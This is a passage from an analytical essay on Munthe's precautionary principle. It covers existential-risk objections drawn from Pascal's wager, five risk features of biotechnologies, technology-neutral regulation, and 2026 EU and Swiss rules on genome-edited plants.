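Häggström first replies that Pascal's wager recommends nothing in particular, because there are many incompatible religions, each with its own conditions for salvation. Munthe answers that there are also countless imaginable catastrophes, so either they call for so many conflicting precautions that no particular action follows, or people should spend everything on preventing the first one they think of. In the latter case, the same reasoning would require them to devote themselves to the first religion they come across.

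This answer misses a difference between the two cases. Worshipping one god may offend another, so the reasons can cancel out. Protection against meteorites doesn't usually make a pandemic more likely, and the two compete only for money, which people can divide between them. Munthe anticipated this point in his original post, objecting that there are so many possible catastrophes that each would get too little money to matter. But some useful steps, such as looking for dangerous asteroids, are fairly cheap.

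The second reply is that the likelihoods of existential risks are much better supported than those of religious teachings. Munthe compares this to a rule of ignoring very small probabilities, and he considers any such cut-off arbitrary. Its results can depend on how people describe a danger. Suppose people ignore anything less likely than one in a million. A disaster with a probability of one in 100,000 would count, but if analysts divided it into a hundred equally likely versions, each would fall below the limit. One could instead set a minimum quality of evidence, but Munthe thinks choosing that minimum requires deciding how much effort uncertain dangers deserve, which is the original question.

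Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile review of Häggström's book, attributes a related point to him, that an unknown probability need not be low. The reviewer objects that Pascal also treated the probability of God's existence as unknown. The review also describes a case in which Häggström himself rejects the extreme reasoning. An American president learns of a one in a million chance that somebody in Germany can set off a doomsday weapon, and could remove the danger by killing everyone in the country. Häggström says the president must not do it, whatever the expected values are. So he accepts at least some moral limits on what people may do to prevent extinction, but a limit on killing doesn't show when to stop spending.

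The comparison with Pascal also depends on how likely the danger is. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on an effective altruism forum, most people who work on AI safety don't regard the risks as extremely remote, and worries about Pascal's wager hardly apply to a risk of one in ten or one in a hundred. *Pascal's mugging*, on the EA Forum, compares such work with voting in an election, which also offers a small chance of affecting something important. These points answer the charge that every concern about extinction is a wager like Pascal's, but not the black hole argument, because a likelier catastrophe gives people an even stronger reason to keep spending.

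The argument also doesn't need Pascal's infinite rewards. Balfour (2020), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a mugger who persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. Pascal hardly believes him, but paying still has a higher expected value than refusing. In Balfour's version, the mugger exploits a descendant of Pascal by citing research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

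Häggström's last reply is that he and others recommend only a moderate amount of investigation. Munthe doubts that all of them are so moderate, since Bostrom has called for making the prevention of existential risk a global priority. He also asks what justifies the moderation, since the possible loss of everything, if it is a reason to begin investigating, seems to remain a reason to continue. This argument is his best answer, and it also applies to his own theory.

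### Two proposed limits

Munthe offers two ways to limit the investigation. The first uses the idea of a good-enough option. He imagines ten options for a new technology, from O0, using it immediately, to O9, never using it. From O1 to O8, people spend more and more time and money clarifying the danger and finding ways to manage it. If O5 is good enough, then O1 to O4 are irresponsible, and more so the less investigation they involve, while the price of precaution becomes harder to justify from O6 to O9. Under O5, people investigate for a fair amount of time and then decide, knowing that they could have learned more.

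The claim that more cautious options also become harder to justify extends the theory. Relative progressiveness originally counted only against *riskier* options, and the claim doesn't follow from that. To reach it, one must also assume that once an investigation is good enough, there is much less reason to improve on it, which someone worried about extinction will deny.

The standard for "good enough" also has to be absolute. If O5 were only a compromise between the extremes, a nearly infinite reason for caution would move the compromise all the way toward spending everything. Munthe says that under an absolute standard, people need not close their public services or stop working on clean drinking water and antibiotic resistance to prepare for a possible move to other stars. This conclusion is sensible, but the standard can't support it because Munthe hasn't worked the standard out.

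Munthe's second proposal is to fix stopping points in advance, because he thinks people are reluctant to begin a huge project with no clear end and, once they have begun, keep finding reasons to continue. Without stopping points, they will neglect existential risks and spend too much on lesser ones. A government could fund ten years of research on a danger, with a review after five and conditions for ending the programme early. The exact numbers can be somewhat arbitrary, because the plan only has to work reasonably well.

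Munthe finds this proposal slightly more promising than the first. It is easier to put into practice, although he supports its psychological claims by appealing to readers' experience rather than citing studies. But it explains only why there should be a limit, not why the limit should be low. If the reasons for investigating are unlimited, the best stopping point is the most demanding one that people will tolerate, which could be very demanding if the public is frightened.

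## A regulatory system for old and new technologies alike

Governments usually make these judgements through laws that specify which activities officials examine and what they do about them. Many countries apply special rules to organisms because they have been genetically modified. Munthe argues in his report for the ECNH that this is the wrong criterion. He instead compares biotechnologies by five features that affect how much harm they may do and how well people can foresee it.

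### Five features

*Granularity* is how finely a technique intervenes in matter. Moving a species to a new habitat is very coarse, while changing the structure of a DNA molecule is much finer. Scientists can study fine interventions closely in a laboratory and often contain them there. Outside the laboratory, their effects are much harder to predict, and extremely fine interventions are hard to contain at all. Munthe compares them to the radioactive particles in a nuclear power plant, which need elaborate shielding.

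*Complexity* concerns the system the technique affects, which may be a few cells in a dish or an entire ecosystem. *Width and longevity* are how far the effects spread and how long they last. A flying animal can carry a change much further than a plant that grows in only one kind of habitat, and heritable changes pass from one generation to the next without further intervention.

*Reversibility* is whether people can undo the effects. Undoing them may be possible in principle but not in practice, if nobody can afford years of monitoring and a team ready to intervene.

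Finally, *holistic understanding* is how well people grasp the whole causal context, including markets and laws. A biologist may know exactly what a gene does in a plant without knowing what will happen when thousands of farmers grow the plant and spray the same herbicide on it.

All five are matters of degree. The table shows how they apply to conventional breeding, to genome editing, which changes DNA at a chosen place, and to gene drives. A gene drive makes offspring more likely than usual to inherit a particular genetic variant, so the variant spreads quickly through a population.

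| Feature | Conventional breeding | Genome editing | Gene drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Whole organisms | Inside the DNA molecule | Inside the DNA molecule |
| Complexity | High, since most farms are open to nature | Low in the laboratory, high after release | High, since the drive has to work in a population |
| Width and longevity | Often wide and lasting | Small in the laboratory, similar to breeding after release | Very wide and lasting |
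| Reversibility | Breeders can destroy unwanted stock, but not variants that have spread in the wild | Good in the laboratory, poor after spread in the wild | Very poor after release |
| Holistic understanding | Limited | Limited | Limited, and worse the wider the effects |

Breeding and genome editing differ much less outside the laboratory than inside it. Munthe says that once an organism is in contact with a complex natural system, the precision of editing makes no difference to how far the organism's effects spread or whether people can reverse them. Gene drives are a special case because their whole purpose is to spread a variant, though the variant itself can come from any source, including ordinary breeding.

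Munthe also makes the stronger claim that the oldest techniques, such as reshaping landscapes and moving species, are more likely than newer ones to cause widespread, irreversible effects that nobody understands, because people can't use them behind barriers. This is plausible for the techniques as people have used them, but the comparison is partly between centuries of farming and laboratory experiments. Munthe adds that the danger of each use depends on its purpose and scale.

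The features are best used as a checklist of what to investigate, because they don't add up to a score. Munthe gives no method for comparing a reversible but poorly understood technique with a well-understood but irreversible one, and fine granularity can make a technique either safer or more dangerous.

### The argument for technology neutrality

*Technology-neutral regulation* consists of rules triggered by features relevant to risk and benefit, whatever the technology's type or age. Munthe's argument for it runs roughly as follows:

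1. Only an activity's possible benefits and harms, and the quality of the information about them, can give precautionary reasons for or against it.
2. Regulators must apply the same rules to activities that are similar in these respects.
3. Old and new technologies can be similar in these respects, and so can modified and unmodified organisms.
4. So precaution can't justify a rule that applies only to new technologies or only to modified organisms.

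Artificial mutation is a good example of the overlap between old and new technologies. Plant breeders use radiation or toxic chemicals to cause random mutations and then keep the plants they want. Genome editing can produce the same mutation on purpose and leave no trace of the method. Two plants produced by these different methods may therefore have identical DNA, and it would be strange to think that only one of them threatens the ecosystem.

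Munthe concludes that governments should apply whatever hurdles they choose to all biotechnologies on equal terms, not that they should abolish their rules on modified organisms. A government could do this by relaxing the rules for modified crops or by tightening them for conventional ones, and neutrality is no reason to prefer either.

The argument is weaker against using a category as a rough sign of danger. A minimum driving age excludes some careful teenagers and admits some reckless adults, but it is easy to enforce and works well enough. Munthe accepts that a good regulatory system will get some individual cases wrong. So a critic who shows that similar cases fall on both sides of a legal line must also show that the line predicts danger badly, or that regulators could reasonably use a better one. The identical plants make this plausible for genetic modification, but it is much less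 plausible for gene drives, since nearly every release would have wide, lasting effects that are hard to reverse.

Munthe does allow temporary rules aimed at a single technology. They can be justified when knowledge about a new technology has drastic gaps, because a simple rule that covers all of it is easy to understand and enforce. In the 1975 Asilomar moratorium, for example, scientists halted live uses of recombinant DNA, then a new way of combining genetic material, while they learned more about it. But regulators must revisit such rules regularly, because the justification for them disappears as research clarifies how the technology works.

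### Long use as evidence of safety

An obvious objection is that a technology's age matters because it provides evidence. Suppose that farmers have grown a crop for a hundred years without a disaster. If the chance of a disaster had been 3 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been less than 5 percent (0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.048). A crop introduced last year has no such record. The two crops therefore differ in the quality of the information about them, which Munthe counts as relevant in his own argument.

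Munthe accepts this where people have documented the effects, but he thinks most confidence in older biotechnologies comes from bias. When farmers first adopted these methods, they had few alternatives, and people still tolerate drawbacks they could now avoid. They also assume the bad effects are in the past. People in rich countries today are those for whom the history of agriculture turned out well, so their experience is a poor sample of what could have happened.

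The calculation above also assumes that the chance of disaster is the same every year. If a farming method gradually depletes the soil, a very bad harvest may follow a hundred good ones.

These are good reasons to examine old technologies, but they don't establish Munthe's conclusion that assessing new ones is only "marginally more important". He cites no studies to show how strong the bias is, and he admits that the knowledge gaps are often deep and wide before anyone has tested a technology thoroughly. A long record of use should count as evidence against harms that somebody would have noticed. Those include many kinds of harm if scientists have monitored a crop closely, but little more than conspicuous disasters if nobody has checked the soil or the insects.

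### Threshold, standard and measures

Munthe proposes a system with three parts. An *entry threshold* determines which technologies regulators must examine, an ethical standard determines how they weigh benefits, risks and knowledge gaps, and a range of measures lets them act on the result.

The entry threshold is the degree of danger or ignorance at which a technology becomes subject to precautionary regulation. Some theorists would ignore very unlikely harms, while others would consider only how severe a harm could be. Munthe describes an approach that combines likelihood and severity. Under this approach, a nuclear power plant needs regulation because an accident would be so serious, while an activity that is very likely to cause trivial harm may not. In his own model, a technology avoids review only if people know its risks and benefits very well and none of the risks is likely or severe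 enough to require review.

A lower threshold covers more technologies and means giving up more for the sake of precaution. Munthe doesn't say where the threshold should be, but he allows a rigid one, such as a rule that every biotechnology that interacts with complex natural systems must undergo review. To be consistent, that rule would have to include conventional farming.

His model may lead him in that direction anyway. He says that people do not have a holistic understanding of any type of biotechnology, old or new. If "very good knowledge" requires such understanding, practically everything that people use outdoors must be reviewed, and the threshold no longer separates technologies that need review from those that don't. Regulators would need a less demanding test, or a quick first review that clears most cases.

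Munthe does suggest a way to save work. The review can start with the benefits, compared with those of the alternatives. If they are too small to justify even a minor risk, regulators can reject the application without a costly safety assessment. Otherwise they go on to weigh the benefits against the risks and knowledge gaps, and may give extra weight to harm or require more of risky options when a good-enough option is available. They then choose a measure:

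| Measure | Typical situation |
|---|---|
| Permission | People understand the technology well and it poses no serious danger |
| Time-limited permission | It is acceptable for now, but regulators should reassess it later |
| Conditional permission | It is acceptable only with safeguards, such as barriers, monitoring or inspections |
| Moratorium | The knowledge gaps are drastic, but research could narrow them |
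| Ban | The known dangers are serious and the benefits small or absent |
| Phasing out | A better alternative has made an established use irresponsible |

A moratorium has to allow the research needed to end it, which avoids the trap Harris and Holm described. Even an indefinite ban may need reassessment if the evidence changes or the alternatives disappear.

Phasing out older uses departs furthest from current practice. If regulators only screen new products, a safer crop may reach the market while farmers keep growing the older, worse one. Munthe expects people who profit from an old technology to resist losing it, and he accepts that a workable system may have to let some older uses continue. This is realistic, but it means regulators will treat similar cases differently for political reasons.

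### Families of products and international rules

Munthe assesses whole regulatory systems because the dangers of individual products can add up. Suppose a regulator approves twenty crops, each with at most a 1 percent chance of producing a troublesome resistant weed. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one such weed could be as high as about 18 percent. In reality, the crops may also make one another more dangerous, because farmers who use the same herbicide on all of them expose more weeds to it.

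Munthe says that European regulators assess modified crops one at a time and do not examine the combined effect of similar crops. Drug licensing has the same gap, because a regulator that examines each antibiotic separately misses how antibiotics in the environment drive resistance. Munthe therefore wants reviews to cover the use likely to follow from an approval, including use of similar products.

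This creates a problem of fairness. If the total danger becomes unacceptable with the twentieth crop, the regulator has to refuse that crop, even though it may be no more dangerous than the first. To treat the crops alike, the regulator would have to restrict all twenty, for instance by limiting the total area that farmers may plant.

The same reasoning leads Munthe to favour international rules. The major risks come from the combined use of a technology around the world, and national policies that look reasonable individually may add up to too much precaution or too little. For example, one country's ban on selling a modified food barely affects the risks of growing the crop elsewhere, although a systematic barrier to sales could make growing it less profitable. But international agreements are hard to reach, and governments are reluctant to reopen a flawed one in case they end up with none.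 Munthe thinks reopening such agreements is increasingly worth that risk as new methods make the old legal categories obsolete.

### Two applications

Munthe mentions proposals to use gene-drive mosquitoes against the Zika virus but does not assess them in detail. Suppose a disease has no vaccine or effective treatment, and a gene drive could make mosquitoes unable to carry it. The drive would cross any plausible entry threshold because it would spread widely in an ecosystem and be hard to reverse. It would also pass the test for benefits. Because no good-enough option exists yet, Munthe's standard would permit more risk than if there were a decent vaccine.

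Choosing a measure is harder. Time-limited permission makes little sense for an irreversible release, since permission for five years would in effect be permanent. Regulators can require contained research first, but eventually they must decide whether to release the mosquitoes.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe drive would prevent 600 deaths a year, and that five years of research would show for certain whether it is safe. If it is safe, waiting allows 3,000 preventable deaths. If it isn't, releasing it does damage as bad as 50,000 deaths, even after subtracting the lives it saves. A risk-neutral regulator should wait if the chance of danger is above about 5.7 percent (3,000 ÷ 53,000). If the regulator gives the damage double weight, the threshold falls to about 2.9 percent (3,000 ÷ 103,000). When the chance of danger is between these two thresholds, the decision depends on a weight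 that Munthe doesn't specify. If deaths from the disease also get double weight, the threshold returns to 5.7 percent. Since mosquitoes cross borders, one country's regulator shouldn't make this decision alone.

The herbicide-tolerant crop is easier to judge. In Munthe's example, its main benefit is a minor economic gain for the company that sells both the crop and the herbicide, while resistant weeds could harm many other people. If existing crops already provide a good-enough harvest, the new one fails at the first stage of the review. The exact weight given to harm hardly matters, since even a risk-neutral regulator would reject a small private gain that came with a larger expected harm to others.

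The result depends on the entry threshold. A regulator that looks at one such crop in isolation may find the risk too small to examine, and the crop would go on sale without anyone asking about its benefits. The result also depends on the crop having no other important benefits. If it saved poor farmers a great deal of work, the regulator would have to do the full weighing. Either way, neutrality requires the same treatment for a conventionally bred crop that tolerates the same herbicide.

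### European Union law in 2026

In 2017, Munthe expected genome-edited organisms to fall outside the existing rules on genetically modified organisms. But in July 2018, the EU's Court of Justice held that those rules covered organisms from newer mutation techniques. The European Parliament and Council have since changed the rules for some plants through their *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). According to the *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028.

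The Regulation covers plants that developers have made by editing DNA or by inserting genetic material that conventional breeders could also have used. It divides them into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant's genetic changes must stay within limits on number, type and size. Once officials have verified this, the plant is exempt from the rules on genetically modified organisms. Category 2 plants still need authorisation under an adapted form of those rules.

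These rules partly match Munthe's proposal. Lawmakers exempted category 1 plants because their risks are comparable to those of conventional plants, so the exemption treats like cases alike. They relied on scientific work by bodies such as the European Food Safety Authority. For category 2 plants, officials normally require monitoring and may reassess an authorisation when new information appears. They also consider a history of safe use when deciding how much data to request, which Munthe could accept if that history is documented.

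But whether the new system covers a plant still depends on the technique used to produce it. The European Commission's explanatory page *New genomic techniques* describes the system as based on the plants' "characteristics", yet it never covers a conventionally bred plant, whatever its characteristics. A category 1 plant needs official verification and a label on its seed, and organic farmers may not grow it, while none of this applies to a conventional plant with the same DNA.

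Counting genetic changes is also an indirect way to measure danger. Munthe points out that deleting a very small piece of DNA can switch off a specific function in a cell. This is a reason to look at what a plant does, but not to treat edited plants more strictly, since conventional breeding can have the same result.

Lawmakers did this for herbicide tolerance. They excluded edited plants with this trait from category 1 because growing them can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying. The European Parliament and Council write that this can happen "regardless of the breeding technique". Munthe would agree, but he would also apply the restriction to conventionally bred plants, which the Regulation doesn't cover.

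The gene-drive mosquito stays under the older rules because the Regulation excludes animals, fungi and microorganisms. Lawmakers excluded them because less is known about them, which is the right kind of reason on Munthe's account. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists the lack of a separate route for edited farm animals and microorganisms as one of the reform's remaining limitations. Category 1 status does not depend on a plant's benefits or on how it compares with the alternatives, although developers of some category 2 plants can get a faster assessment if the traits may make farming more sustainable.

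### Swiss law in 2026

Switzerland has had a moratorium on growing genetically modified organisms since 2005. It also covers organisms from new breeding technologies, according to *Bundesgesetz über Pflanzen aus neuen Züchtungstechnologien* (2025), a report by the federal environment office (BAFU) on a draft law for such plants. Parliament had asked the government for a risk-based approval system. The draft law was open for consultation in 2025, and edited plants were still under the moratorium in July 2026, according to economiesuisse's *Neue Züchtungsverfahren* (2026).

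The business federation economiesuisse says the draft would make growing Swiss-made edited varieties practically impossible. Opponents of genetic engineering object in Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei's *Neues Gentechnik-Spezialgesetz hebelt Vorsorgeprinzip aus und führt Konsument:innen in die Irre* (2025) that the draft undermines the precautionary principle and creates loopholes in risk assessment. They want edited plants to stay under the existing law on genetic engineering.

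Both the draft and the existing law apply to plants because of how they were made, so neither is technology-neutral. Munthe's argument doesn't determine how strict the Swiss should be, because they could satisfy it by scrutinizing conventional plants just as closely. But it does make the moratorium harder to defend. He allows a temporary rule for one technology while the knowledge gaps are drastic. After 21 years, the moratorium's supporters need to show which gaps remain and why they are worse than those for the conventional crops that Swiss farmers may already plant.
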